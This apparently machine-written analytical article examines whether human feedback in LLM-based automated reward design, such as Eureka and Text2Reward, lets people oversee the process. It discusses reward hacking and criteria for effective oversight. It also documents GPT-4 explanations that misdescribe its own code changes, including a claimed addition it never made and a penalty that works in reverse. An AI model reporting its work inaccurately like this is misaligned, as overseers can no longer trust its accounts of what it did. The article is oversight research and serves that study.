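# Human feedback in automated reward design: does it keep people in charge?

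## How automated reward design works and where people can step in

In automated reward design, a language model, instead of an engineer, writes the scoring rule from which a robot or other software agent learns. The language model writes the rule as code, a training program uses it to train the agent, and the language model then revises the code based on how the agent behaved. The cycle can run unattended, but several versions let a person comment on the behaviour, choose between results or change the code before the next round. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that set the pattern for much of the later work. Ma, Liang and colleagues wanted such an algorithm to stay "compatible with human oversight to assure safety and alignment". How much the person decides depends on how the cycle works and which step they can influence.

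### A robot arm and a drawer

The underlying technique is reinforcement learning: an agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour so that the numbers add up to more. The code that produces the number is the reward function. Training yields a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A recorded run of a policy, which people usually watch as a video, is a rollout. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that training pushes up as

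$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The environment fixes the situations, the available actions and their consequences. Somebody has to write $R$.

One of Eureka's 29 simulated tasks has a robot arm open a cabinet drawer. The benchmark counts an attempt as a success if the drawer's position passes 0.39 in the simulator's units, and as a failure otherwise. Training on that test alone works badly, since an untrained arm flails about, almost never opens the drawer, and so almost never receives anything but zero. The usual remedy is to add hints. For this task Eureka's language model, GPT-4, wrote a reward function that comes to

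$$R=\frac{1}{1+20d}+e^{-20(l+r)}+e^{20x}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the handle, $l$ and $r$ are the distances of the two fingers from the handle, and $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms never exceed 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 when it is open far enough to count as a success, so the arm gets a small reward for approaching the handle and then a much larger one for opening the drawer.

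The new reward's improvement over training on the bare success test was about twelve times the gap between the benchmark's human-written reward and that baseline. The new reward also correlated negatively (−0.30) with the human-written one, so moments of behaviour that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. A person who vets such code by checking whether it resembles what an expert would write may therefore learn little. The new reward has no term for force, speed or damage to the cabinet.

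### The reward design problem

An engineer who writes hints like these cares about the drawer and uses the hints only as a means. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this difference between means and goal into a formal problem by separating the reward an agent learns to maximise from the fitness by which its designer judges the outcome. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements 14 published methods in one framework, describes how they searched for a reward. Each candidate gave a value to every combination of a few features, such as the agent's hunger and thirst. They trained an agent on each candidate and chose the reward whose agent accumulated the most fitness over its lifetime.

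Ma and colleagues adapted this to language models by requiring every component to be code and by stating the task as a sentence. The problem is then to find reward code $R$ that maximises

$$F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes $R$, trains an agent in environment $M$, and returns a policy. The fitness function $F$ then scores that policy, and is separate from the reward used in training. In the drawer task, $F$ is the 0.39 test. For a robot that has to lift a cube and hold it for two seconds, eight successful holds in ten attempts would give $F=0.8$.

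In this expression, only $F$ represents what the designer wants. This limits which cases of reward hacking, meaning scoring highly on the reward or fitness function without doing what the designer wanted, the search can catch. Suppose a policy hacks $R$ by hovering beside the handle to collect the proximity terms. Its fitness stays at zero, so the search drops that reward. If a policy hacks $F$ instead, the search keeps the reward that produced it and builds on it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example from assistive robotics. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the environment's own reference reward, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A better search over $R$ would not have helped, because the flaw was in the measure of success.

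### One pass through the loop

Most published methods run the same reward design loop, and each full pass is called an iteration. The language model first generates reward functions from the task description and, usually, the environment's source code. Eureka samples 16 candidates at once because any single one may crash. The chance that all of them crash falls exponentially as the number of candidates grows, and with 16, at least one ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried.

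The next step is verification, which screens out faulty reward code before training because training takes a lot of compute. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a typical version: a sandbox that permits only a few operations runs the new code on dummy inputs, and an error sends the code back to the language model for up to three retries. A reward function that runs without error passes the sandbox even if it rewards the wrong behavior. CARD, another of the benchmarked methods, also checks whether a new reward ranks stored successful runs above stored failures, and skips training if it doesn't.

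The loop then trains a separate policy with each surviving candidate and evaluates the result. Methods differ most in this evaluation. Eureka computes $F$. Others use no benchmark score and rely on a vision-language model judge, which scores or criticises a rollout from images in place of a person. The loop usually keeps only the highest scorer, though some methods maintain a whole population. The language model then receives the winner and some account of how it did, and writes a revised batch.

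Eureka's standard procedure runs 5 iterations with 16 candidate reward functions each, and repeats that run 5 times independently for each task. That makes 80 reward functions per run and 400 per task, and each one that executes is used to train a policy. A person who wanted to see every result for a single task would have to watch several hundred videos.

Eureka calls the account that accompanies the winner "reward reflection". The prompt requires each reward function to return its components separately. The system logs every component and the fitness score at intervals during training, then pastes these values into the next prompt with some generic advice: if success stays near zero, rewrite everything; if a component barely moves, rescale, rewrite or drop it; if one component is much larger than the others, rescale it. In one published example, a simulated humanoid was learning to run,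 and its speed term had climbed from about 1 to about 204 during training while its posture term stayed at roughly 3.3. GPT-4 identified the flat posture term, rescaled both terms and added a penalty for energy use, and the fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and left only the fitness score, average normalised performance on one of their two task suites fell by 28.6%.

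So the reflection is useful, but it contains only numbers about quantities that somebody already chose to measure. A limp does not appear in it if no component tracks the limp and it does not lower the score. A human observer could in principle notice and report it.

### Five places where a person can act

Before the loop starts, a person can write the first reward function or define the fitness function. Between iterations, they can comment on rollouts, rank results or edit the code. A loop that uses any of these last three to guide the next revision is running in a human feedback mode.

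Eureka can start from a human-written reward function instead of its own first batch. The system trains on it, produces the reflection, and continues as usual. The person chooses the starting point and signals which quantities matter. Ma and colleagues suspect that this suits people's strengths, because designers tend to know the relevant variables but are worse at turning them into a reward. However, the next revision may rescale or delete any term in the person's code, including one added for safety, and if that term lowers fitness, selection will favour candidates without it.

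Defining the fitness function $F$ gives a person much more influence, since every selection in every iteration depends on it. But the person has to settle $F$ before seeing any behaviour, and has to express it in quantities that the simulator can compute. Someone who anticipated that the arm might pull too hard could make the drawer test fail when it does, but otherwise any behaviour that opens the drawer would pass. Ma and colleagues concede that a task metric "may not fully align with human intent", and that open-ended tasks may have no metric.

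Comments can repair some of this afterwards. *Text2Reward* (2023) runs the trained policy, asks a person for feedback and refines the reward code, and Eureka has a variant in which the person's words replace the reward reflection. A remark such as "it slams the drawer" can bring in a concern that nobody wrote into $F$. But the language model has to turn the remark into code and training has to turn the code into behaviour, and the point can get lost at either step. People can also comment only on what they notice, and force is hard to see on video. Eureka's standard prompt carries forward only the latest reward function and its reflection, so a remark that replaces the reflection is lost after one revision unless the new code incorporates it.

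When people rank candidates, they carry out the selection step. In REvolve, a method for tasks such as driving where good behaviour is hard to quantify, people compare pairs of rollout videos, and an Elo rating, the system used to rate chess players, turns their choices into the fitness score $F$. A ranking cannot add an option that the language model never generated. It also cannot reject the whole batch, because the best of sixteen bad policies still comes first. How much a person sees also depends on whether models have already sorted the candidates. In a method built for the racing game Gran Turismo, a vision-language model describes pairs of clips, a language model picks the better of each pair, and the person gives feedback on the overall winner.

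Editing the code is the most exact of the five, and it demands the most. An example from Eureka's own appendix shows why. A simulated hand was learning to turn an object to a target orientation, and GPT-4 proposed a penalty for spinning the object too fast, with an explanation in plain English to that effect. The code subtracts

$$e^{-10(\omega-5)}$$

whenever the rotation speed $\omega$ exceeds 5. At a speed just over 5 the penalty is close to 1. At 5.5 it is under 0.01, and at 6 it has all but vanished. The faster the object spins, the less the agent pays, which is the reverse of the explanation. The fitness score rose anyway, from 9.29 to 10.43. A person who read only the explanation would have had no reason to object. A person who read the formula with some care could have flipped a sign, though the next revision would have been free to change it again. Only an edit after the final iteration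 is safe from that, and then somebody has to retrain the policy.

Human input is optional at all of these points. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists who or what does the judging in twelve methods, and a person does it in one, the interactive variant of Text2Reward. For REvolve and the Gran Turismo method, it uses automated variants from the original papers, with a benchmark score or a language model in place of people. This is sensible for a benchmark that has to run hundreds of searches, but it means the count does not measure how practitioners work. The count does show how easily the loop runs without a person, since the loop needs only a score, a preference or a remark, which can come from any source.

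### What being in charge would require

A person can fill one of these slots without deciding anything. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most usable account of what else effective oversight requires. They start from the premise that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They had high-risk AI applications and the European AI Act in mind, but one could also check each of these four conditions in a reward design loop.

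Causal power is the "power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting in which nobody considers the person's input. For a reward design loop, this suggests rerunning the same task with the opposite comment, or with none, and checking whether the final policy differs in the respect the comment was about. One pair of runs is not enough, because training is noisy and two runs on identical code can diverge. Ma and colleagues train with each final reward five times and average the results to get a reliable score. A comment has causal power if changing it shifts the policy in the intended direction by more than chance would.

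They define epistemic access as "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", which covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would do. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a reviewer who has a video of the itch-scratching robot and no force reading can't tell how hard it is pressing, which is the one fact that matters. Comparing the reviewer's verdicts with measurements the reviewer did not see would test whether the reviewer knows enough.

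Self-control means that the person can settle on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses the same four conditions and links self-control to stimulating work and reviewer autonomy. Watching the hundredth video of a drawer does not naturally provide either. The last condition, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to oversee the system properly. Sterz and colleagues warn that role conflicts can interfere with this. In reward design, the engineer who reviews the policy is often also the one who needs it to work by a deadline.

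The conditions are less separate in practice than in theory. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, as one would expect, but they also felt less knowledgeable. These are self-reported feelings from a setting very different from reward code, so they are limited evidence. Still, they make it plausible that a reviewer whose comments change nothing will also come to understand less of what is happening.

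Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. A workable standard for a reward design loop is that a person is in charge to the extent that their decisions change the final policy in the way they intended, and that those decisions depend on whether the policy is acceptable. The rerun described above tests the first condition, but the second needs a separate measure.

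### Rubber-stamping as two rates

Rubber-stamping is approval that the person would have given whether or not the result was acceptable. Whether it is happening depends on how often the reviewer rejects bad results ($r_B$) and how often they reject good ones ($r_G$). A useful reviewer has a high $r_B$ and a low $r_G$, while a reviewer who only rubber-stamps has $r_B=r_G$.

The level of the two rates does not matter for this, only the gap. Somebody who approves everything has both at zero. Somebody who rejects a tenth of all results, regardless of quality, looks more diligent and contributes exactly as little. Let $g$ be the share of results that are good before review. The share of good results among those the reviewer approves is then

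$$\frac{g(1-r_G)}{g(1-r_G)+(1-g)(1-r_B)}$$

and if $r_B=r_G$ this reduces to $g$, so the approval has told nobody anything. With $g=0.8$, $r_B=0.9$ and $r_G=0.1$ it comes to about 0.97, and the share of bad results among the approved ones has fallen from one in five to about one in forty.

The approval rate, which a company would find easiest to report, cannot replace the two rates. If 95% of results are good, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of all results, and so does a reviewer who rejects one in twenty at random.

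Two things complicate the measurement. First, someone has to identify the bad results by a standard other than the fitness function that selected them. Otherwise, a policy that hacks $F$ counts as good, and a reviewer who rejects it counts as wrong. Second, the reviewer needs a way to reject results. If the interface only lets the reviewer pick the better of two rollouts, they can't reject both when both are bad, so $r_B$ is zero in those cases however attentive the reviewer is.

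## What the builders' own demonstrations show

The people who built reward design loops also ran the first tests of human input to them, and nearly all of these tests measure whether the trained behaviour improved. An improvement doesn't establish oversight, since a comment can improve a policy even if the commenter cannot reject a bad one. Whether a result counts as an improvement also depends heavily on the comparison the builders chose.

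### Starting from a person's reward function

Ma and colleagues ran two experiments on human input to Eureka. The first tested whether it helps to start the loop from a human-written reward function. They chose several two-handed manipulation tasks that differed in how the human-written reward compared with the one Eureka wrote without it. They took the human-written code from the benchmark, where researchers active in reinforcement learning had written it for their own purposes, and only tidied it.

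On every task the builders chose, the result beat both the human reward and plain Eureka. Plain Eureka is a reasonable control because the human code replaces a batch of candidates without giving the loop extra rounds. So this is decent evidence that the human code helped, at least on these tasks and as measured by the benchmark's success tests.

Two published revisions show how GPT-4 changed human-written reward code. In the first, one simulated hand holds a kettle and the other a bucket, and they have to bring the spout to the bucket. The human-written reward had a success rate of 11%, and the best revision after one iteration reached 91%. GPT-4 kept all three of the person's terms but changed their relative weights. In the original, bringing the spout closer to the bucket earned twice as much per unit of distance as bringing the fingers closer to the handles. In the revision, it earned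 roughly 33 times as much as bringing the right hand's fingers closer and 50 times as much as bringing the left hand's fingers closer. This fits Ma and colleagues' suspicion that designers know which quantities matter but are worse at weighting them.

The second revision is less reassuring. Two hands had to throw an object from one palm to the other, and success rose from 33% to 64%. With $d$ as the object's distance from its target position and $\theta$ as its angle from the target orientation, the human reward was

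$$e^{-(10d+0.2\theta)}$$

and GPT-4's revision comes to

$$e^{-(12.5d+0.1\theta)}$$

The revised reward uses the same formula with two constants changed. According to GPT-4's explanation, the change was meant to leave the distance part alone and make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but the code raised the weight on distance and halved the weight on rotation. The benchmark's success test for this task measures only distance, so the search had no basis for rejecting the change. Under the human reward, the rotation error had stayed at about 2.2 radians throughout training, the average for a randomly oriented object, so the first policy was already ignoring orientation. The original designers had wanted orientation to count, but the score nearly doubled when the revision made it count for less.

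Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can improve a reward largely regardless of how good the starting reward is. This helps performance, but in the throwing task the same process worked against what the designers intended. Nobody reviewed any results in this experiment, either.

### Comments in place of statistics

The second experiment used Eureka's human feedback mode, in which a person's comments replace the reward reflection, to make a simulated humanoid run. GPT-4 wrote one new reward function per iteration instead of 16. The published run has five reward functions and four comments. Ma and colleagues seem to have supplied the comments themselves. They kept them colloquial so that they would not require expertise, but the last one asked GPT-4 to restore a penalty that had disappeared from the reward, which someone watching only the video would not have known.

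Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 graduate and undergraduate students who had no part in the research. One showed the runner trained with comments, and the other the best runner from standard Eureka. A large majority preferred the runner trained with comments, even though it was slightly slower. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

The slower speed matters because the fitness function for this task measures only forward speed. A search guided by that function would have discarded the runner that the students liked. A person got that runner by giving comments, which is the paper's best support for the idea that comments can correct a bad measure of success.

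The contribution of the comments themselves is harder to judge, because the two runners differ in more than the source of the feedback. Standard Eureka kept the fastest of 16 candidates at every step and restarted the whole search five times. The commented run had one candidate per step, so no candidate was selected for speed. That difference alone might make its runner look calmer, whatever the comments had been. But dropping the selection was clearly not enough to get a good runner, since the first reward in the commented run, written before anyone had commented, produced something like a forward squat jump. Ma and colleagues could have separated the two effects with a third video, from a run of five successive rewards written without comments, and perhaps a fourth, from a run whose task description asked for an upright gait from the start.

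The twenty raters all judged the same pair of policies, so they provide a sample of only one commented run for judging the method. Their votes show that people prefer one runner to the other, but not whether a second run with equally sensible comments would have produced a limp.

### Stacking cubes and an upside-down ant

The interactive version of *Text2Reward* is closer to what a reviewer outside the laboratory would face. Users see rollout videos and a learning curve, but no code, before they comment, and they don't need to know programming or reinforcement learning.

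The main test used Stack Cube, in which a robot arm has to grasp a cube, place it on another, let go and leave it still. The researchers picked this task because a single attempt at writing the reward usually wasn't enough. They started with three "zero-shot" reward functions, generated from the instruction and a description of the environment. They also used three "few-shot" functions, for which the prompt included a verified reward function for a similar task, but never the solution to Stack Cube. Each function went through two rounds of comments.

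Success rose from zero to about one with few-shot code, but much less with zero-shot code. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the first reward function. If they are right, the comments worked best where expert code had already supplied a good structure. This contrasts with Eureka's finding that the starting reward hardly mattered, possibly because Eureka had 16 candidates per round, detailed statistics and a fitness score to select on, while these comments had to improve a single piece of code. That explanation is a guess, given how few tasks were tested on either side, but it would mean that someone who sees only the video has limited ability to fix badly structured code by commenting.

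The other case involved Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the instruction to "lie down". The first policy made it lie the wrong way up. A user replied that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up", and the next reward produced the right posture. This result is small but probably the more interesting of the two for oversight, because the instruction didn't specify which way up the robot should lie and a person had to supply that preference. On Stack Cube, by contrast, anyone could have seen from a learning curve stuck at zero that the policy was failing. The paper also tested the same instruction without feedback as one of its new movements, and the researchers counted 98% of the 100 rollouts they watched as successes. An approval rate like that depends on whether the people watching have thought about which way up the robot should be.

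The researchers gave all of this feedback themselves, following the rule that the user sees no code. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the method as one in which non-expert users comment on the policy. The method is designed for such users, but none took part in the experiment. Even with the code hidden, builders know which variables the environment exposes and what kind of remark a language model can turn into code. Their results are better read as showing what a skilled commenter can achieve, though a member of the public might do as well.

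### Corrections in conversation

A comment in Text2Reward can be slow to take effect because training a policy on this group of tasks took between half an hour and ten hours. The system in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this wait by using a planner instead of training a policy. The planner continually recomputes the robot's movements to score well on the current reward, so a person can give an instruction, watch the robot respond, and correct it. GPT-4 first expands the instruction into a structured description of the motion, then sets weights and target values for ready-made reward terms, such as the height of the robot's body, rather than writing the reward freely.

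Yu and colleagues demonstrated the dialogue twice. In one demonstration, they got a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk with four instructions, each of which brought the behaviour closer to what they wanted. In the other, they talked a robot hand through putting an apple in a drawer. They ran both demonstrations themselves, with no outside users, repeated dialogues or comparison.

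Their main evaluation is much larger, with 17 tasks, ten generated responses per task and 50 runs of each response, but it does not test correction. A few tasks contain several instructions, all fixed in advance. In one, the scripted user asks the robot to lift a front paw, then says "Good, now lift diagonal paw as well", then says "Good" again and asks it to spin. The praise comes whether or not the paw went up. This is a sensible way to test whether a system can follow a sequence of requests, but a test of oversight would need the second instruction to depend on how the robot carried out the first.

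According to the documentation for the released code, Google DeepMind's *language_to_reward_2023* (2023), the published moonwalk relied on an older simulated robot with unrealistically strong actuators, and the released model cannot do it. Someone watching the original video could have confirmed that the robot moonwalked, and could have guided it there step by step, without learning that no real motor was that strong. When Yu and colleagues moved to a real robot arm, they found that some of the simulated movements were beyond current hardware, so they designed an extra reward term for steady movement. The most important safeguard was therefore code written by engineers who understood the machine.

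The ready-made terms limit what a comment can do. Yu and colleagues give "walk gracefully" as a request that is hard to put into words the system can use, and their design could not handle rewards that change over time. The restriction probably also makes the system easier to steer, because it only has to raise one target value to follow a comment like "lift it even higher". In Eureka or Text2Reward, a comment can lead to any change in the code, including ones nobody asked for.

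### Tests with people since 2025

Later studies use more outside participants, but often as judges of the finished product. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) reports a study in which participants rated how well videos of trained agents matched a written specification. Language models had written the rewards for both groups of agents, in a layered form for one and a flat form for the other. Because both groups had generated rewards, the study compares the two forms more cleanly than a showcase would. In the kitchen task, each participant watched four videos, two per method. The whole session took about 14 minutes on average, and participants could add comments to explain their ratings. The protocol has no step that uses ratings or comments to revise a reward, so participants had no influence on the agents they rated.

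*VIRAL* (2025) goes further and replaces the human commenter with a video-language model, which watches the trained agent and supplies the feedback for the next reward function. One round of this feedback produced rewards that were on average 18.33% better by success rate. People separately judged how well the behaviour matched the meaning of the prompt. The result affects how to read the earlier demonstrations, because it shows that a round of feedback can raise success without any human comment.

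*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) comes closest to a matched test with a person inside the loop. In a racing game, a language model and a human expert each adjusted the weights of a reward function over five iterations. Both received the same prompt after each round and returned new weights, and the rest of the loop stayed the same. The expert made larger changes, and the car's speed and the length of its runs varied more between iterations. The paper describes this as partly exploration and partly a sign that manual tuning is brittle.

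In this setup the expert clearly influenced training, which used the weights they returned. But the expert worked in place of the model and did not supervise it, so the experiment compares two designers. It does not show whether an expert reviewing the model's proposed weights would have changed any of them, or whether the changes would have improved them.

### The same number of rounds without the comments

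The designs differ most in what they hold constant.

| Demonstration | Who supplied the input | Amount of input | Comparison | Equal rounds without the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka with a human-written start, Ma and colleagues | Benchmark designers, beforehand | One reward function per task | Plain Eureka and the human reward | Yes |
| Eureka with comments, Ma and colleagues | Apparently the researchers | Four comments in one run | Best runner from standard Eureka | No |
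| Stack Cube, *Text2Reward* | The researchers | Two rounds on each reward function | The same rewards before the comments | No |
| Ant, *Text2Reward* | The researchers | One correction | The policy before the correction | No |
| Moonwalk, Yu and colleagues | The researchers | Four instructions | None | No |
| Racing game, *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* | A human expert | Five rounds of weights | A language model with the same information | Yes, with the model as designer |

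The missing control matters because these loops improve without people. Eureka's average score rose from iteration to iteration on both of its task suites with no human input. Ma and colleagues ran a control for the automatic part of the system and found that two iterations of 16 candidates did better than 32 candidates written in one go. They report no such control for the human comments.

Stack Cube shows how much could hang on this. The researchers chose a task on which first attempts tend to fail, so some improvement on a second or third attempt is to be expected by luck. Suppose a fresh reward function works with probability $p$, and someone ignores all comments, draws two more and keeps the better one. The chance of ending up with a working reward is

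$$1-(1-p)^2$$

If $p=0.3$, that is 0.51, and the chance that three separate starting points all end well is about 0.13, so luck would be a poor explanation for a success rate near one. If $p=0.7$, the two figures are 0.91 and about 0.75, and the comments might have added very little. A few more training runs without comments would have given an estimate of $p$.

One reason to want such comparisons is that when *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave competing methods the same feedback and training budget, a combination of simple design choices did significantly better than the published methods it tested. Human comments might well still prove useful in a comparison like that. The change in the ant's posture is hard to explain by luck alone, since the comment was specifically about posture. A good control would still give the language model an equal number of rounds with an uninformative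 remark such as "please improve this", and a stricter one would use remarks from a video-language model.

### Improving a result and refusing one

Even perfect controls would not show whether feedback keeps people in charge. All of these demonstrations use the person's input to produce the next version. None reports what happens if the person rejects every version, and none gives a commenter the task of deciding whether a policy may be used outside the design loop. The students who compared Eureka's runners only picked a favourite, so their votes don't show whether they found either gait acceptable.

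The faults were also easy to see on video: a humanoid squat-jumped, an ant was on its back, and a cube never got stacked. The learning curve also revealed the cube failure. None of the demonstrations included a policy that looked good but was bad, such as a runner with a natural gait and destructive forces in its joints. They therefore don't show how often reviewers reject bad policies when the automatic measures would miss the failure. They also don't show how often reviewers reject good policies, because asking for a comment after every round invites a change whether or not the policy needs one.

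A later user study, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), tested whether participants could select reward functions that would improve a policy. When they had only the reward functions to go on, 55% did no better than random selection, so they had the authority to reject a bad reward but could not reliably identify one. Participants complained that the functions were hard to interpret and slow to compare. Most did better when the researchers added a score for how well each reward matched a person's preferences.

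## One published run of human feedback, read line by line

Ma and colleagues printed the whole dialogue behind the humanoid runner that most of their 20 student raters preferred. It includes five reward functions and four comments, so a reader can check whether each comment changed the reward in the way the commenter wanted, which the raters' votes could not show. Ma and colleagues call the dialogue raw, but it omits the simulation code that called the reward functions, so in places they may have behaved differently from how they read.

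### From a squat jump to hopping on one foot

The first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalized energy use and joints at their limits. If the torso leaned too far, the robot received a fixed penalty and the attempt ended. The person replied that the result resembled a "forward squat jump" and asked for forward running. GPT-4 then added a reward for alternating leg movements, a penalty for having both feet off the ground and a reward for an upright torso. The next policy alternated its legs, but the person described it as a "duck walk" with the torso very low.

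The duck walk probably had something to do with a safeguard that GPT-4 left out. Rofunc, a robotics library, includes a copy of NVIDIA's code for this humanoid task, with the original human-written reward. That reward ends the attempt with a fixed penalty once the torso drops below a set height. GPT-4's five functions take the same inputs as the original, including this height limit, but none of them uses it. They check only whether the torso tilts more than about 41 degrees, so a robot that squats with a straight back passes. The value of the original limit is in a separate settings file, so it isn't certain that the limit would have caught this walk.

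In the third reward, GPT-4 doubled the weight on an upright torso and added a penalty for a low torso and a reward for height. The robot now moved forward by hopping on one foot. The person reported this and again asked for upright running, and GPT-4 added penalties for using the legs unequally and for rotating fast. The fourth comment only points out that the low-torso penalty has gone and asks for it back, so the dialogue doesn't show whether the hopping had stopped. The dialogue has no comment on the fifth reward, which presumably trained the runner that the students saw.

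| Term, by its label in the code | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, energy, joint limits, falling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alternating legs | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Both feet off the ground | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Upright torso (weight) | no | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Low torso | no | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Height | no | no | yes | **no** | **no** |
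| Unequal use of legs | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fast rotation | no | no | no | yes | yes |

### Two deletions, one of them repaired

In the fourth reward, GPT-4 dropped both height terms, which it had added one round earlier. Its explanation mentions only additions, including one it did not make. GPT-4 wrote that it could increase the reward for an upright torso, but it left the weight at 2. Dropping the height terms also went against the feedback it was meant to answer, since the person had now asked twice for upright running.

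No video could reveal the missing penalty, so to notice it the person had to compare the new function with the previous one, or at least compare the short summaries that GPT-4 wrote after each. GPT-4 included both a certain height and a low torso position in its summary of the third reward, but neither in its summary of the fourth. With two short functions, the comparison is fairly easy if someone thinks to make it.

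The person asked only for the penalty, and GPT-4 restored only the penalty. Perhaps the reward for height seemed redundant, since both terms concern how high the torso is. They did different jobs, however. Let $h$ be the height of the torso and $r$ everything the robot has earned from the other terms. Leaving aside the check for falling, the third reward comes to

$$R_3=\begin{cases} r+h & \text{if } h\ge 1\\ -1+h & \text{if } h<1\end{cases}$$

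The penalty replaces the robot's reward with −1, rather than subtracting 1 from it, and the code then adds the height. A robot at height 0.5 therefore gets −0.5 and one at 0.9 gets −0.1, so training can push a low robot gradually upwards. The fifth reward has no height term, so every robot below 1 gets −1 however close it is to standing. Nobody in the dialogue decided to remove this gradual incentive, though its loss may have made little difference to this runner, because Rofunc's copy of the task starts each attempt with the torso at 1.34, well above the threshold.

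### How much of the dialogue GPT-4 could see

Eureka usually carries forward only the latest reward function and the feedback on it, which seems an obvious explanation for the deletions. Ma and colleagues call this rule "Markovian", meaning that the next state depends only on the current one, and report that it works well in practice.

The rule cannot explain the deletions by itself. Even under the rule, GPT-4 would have had the third reward in its context when it wrote the fourth, including both height terms and their labels. But it would have lacked the earlier comment about the duck walk, which was the reason for those terms. Without that reason in context, the terms would plausibly have been easier to drop, especially when the latest complaint was about hopping. However, the fifth reward makes it doubtful that the rule applied in this run at all.

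In the fifth reward, GPT-4 brought back the low-torso code unchanged, with the same threshold and value of −1. It wrote that the penalty would discourage the "duck walk", and it reused the code label "Reset if fallen" from the third reward. None of this appears in the fourth reward or in the comment on it. GPT-4 could have arrived at a simple threshold again independently, but it is unlikely to have done the same with the duck walk. Most likely, this run kept the whole dialogue in context.

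Other signs suggest that the prompt was not the usual one. Ma and colleagues list only two changes for this experiment, the single reward per iteration and the human comments. But the five functions also determine when an attempt ends, and they do not return their components separately, although the standard prompt requires it.

This affects how well the transcript serves as evidence about Eureka's human feedback mode. If GPT-4 had worked under the standard rule, the request to restore the penalty "that you added last time" would have referred to code it no longer had. It would have had to make up a new penalty, and the person would have had to check whether it resembled the old one. The person would also have had to remember or write down anything agreed more than one round earlier. The repair in this run went smoothly, probably because the model could still refer to the code it had deleted.

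### Which numbers the reward actually reads

The person caught a missing term, but the terms that stayed also have problems. GPT-4's reward functions use a row of 108 numbers that describes the robot at each moment, and they pick entries by position rather than by a name such as "foot" or "knee". Ma and colleagues print the code that assembles this row. With 21 joints, counting from 0 as the code does, the order is as follows.

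| Entries | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 | Height of the torso |
| 1–3 | Velocity |
| 4–6 | Rotation speed, scaled |
| 7–9 | Yaw, roll and angle to the target |
| 10–11 | How upright the torso is and how well it faces the target |
| 12–32 | Positions of the 21 joints, scaled |
| 33–53 | Speeds of the joints |
| 54–74 | Forces at the joints |
| 75–86 | Force sensors in the feet |
| 87–107 | The robot's latest actions |

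The penalty labeled "both feet off the ground" counts how many of entries 54 and 55 are exactly zero, but those entries are the forces at the first two joints. The foot sensors start at entry 75. Changing the penalty to check entries 75 and 76 would not have been enough, because Rofunc's code gives each foot six values, right foot first, so both entries belong to the right foot.

The count also covers too many robots. Training runs many simulated robots in parallel, one per row, and the line adds up the zeros across all rows, so every robot loses the same amount whether or not it jumped. If the entries had been correct and 300 robots had been in the air, each robot, including those with both feet on the ground, would have lost up to 600 points in that step, far more than it could earn by running. The first mistake probably hid this one, because force readings are rarely exactly zero. The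 total was probably close to zero most of the time, and the penalty had almost no effect.

The wrong position may come from a comment in Rofunc's copy, above the line that assembles the row. The comment lists the sizes of the row's blocks but leaves out the 21 joint forces, so anyone who counts by it gets 54 as the position of the foot sensors. The comment is out of date, because its blocks add up to 81 numbers and the task has 108. The version that Ma and colleagues print doesn't include the comment, so there is no proof that GPT-4 ever saw it. The number could also come from an older layout in the simulation, although Ma and colleagues list this task with 108 observations.

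All five functions also contain smaller mismatches. The penalty for joints at their limits covers 20 of the 21 joints and checks only the upper limits, whereas the human-written original checks both limits of every joint. The opening line takes forward speed from entry 1 of the table of observations. In PyTorch, the library that the code uses, a column selected this way shares its memory with the full table. The next lines subtract penalties from the column in place, so as printed they would overwrite the robot's forward speed in the table. Rofunc's copy fills that table and then passes it directly to the reward function. If Eureka's simulation did the same and the policy read the table afterwards, the policy received a partly computed reward in place of the robot's forward speed.

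Ma and colleagues argue that Eureka's rewards are clean, interpretable and suited to human inspection. They compare a generated reward with a human-written one full of abandoned lines, and the generated one is easier to read. But the task has two blocks, each with its own goal, and the generated reward measures one object's distance to both goals. Clear labels and tidy layout make it easy to see what a term is meant to do, but a reader has to look up the variables to check that it does it.

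### The "leg" terms

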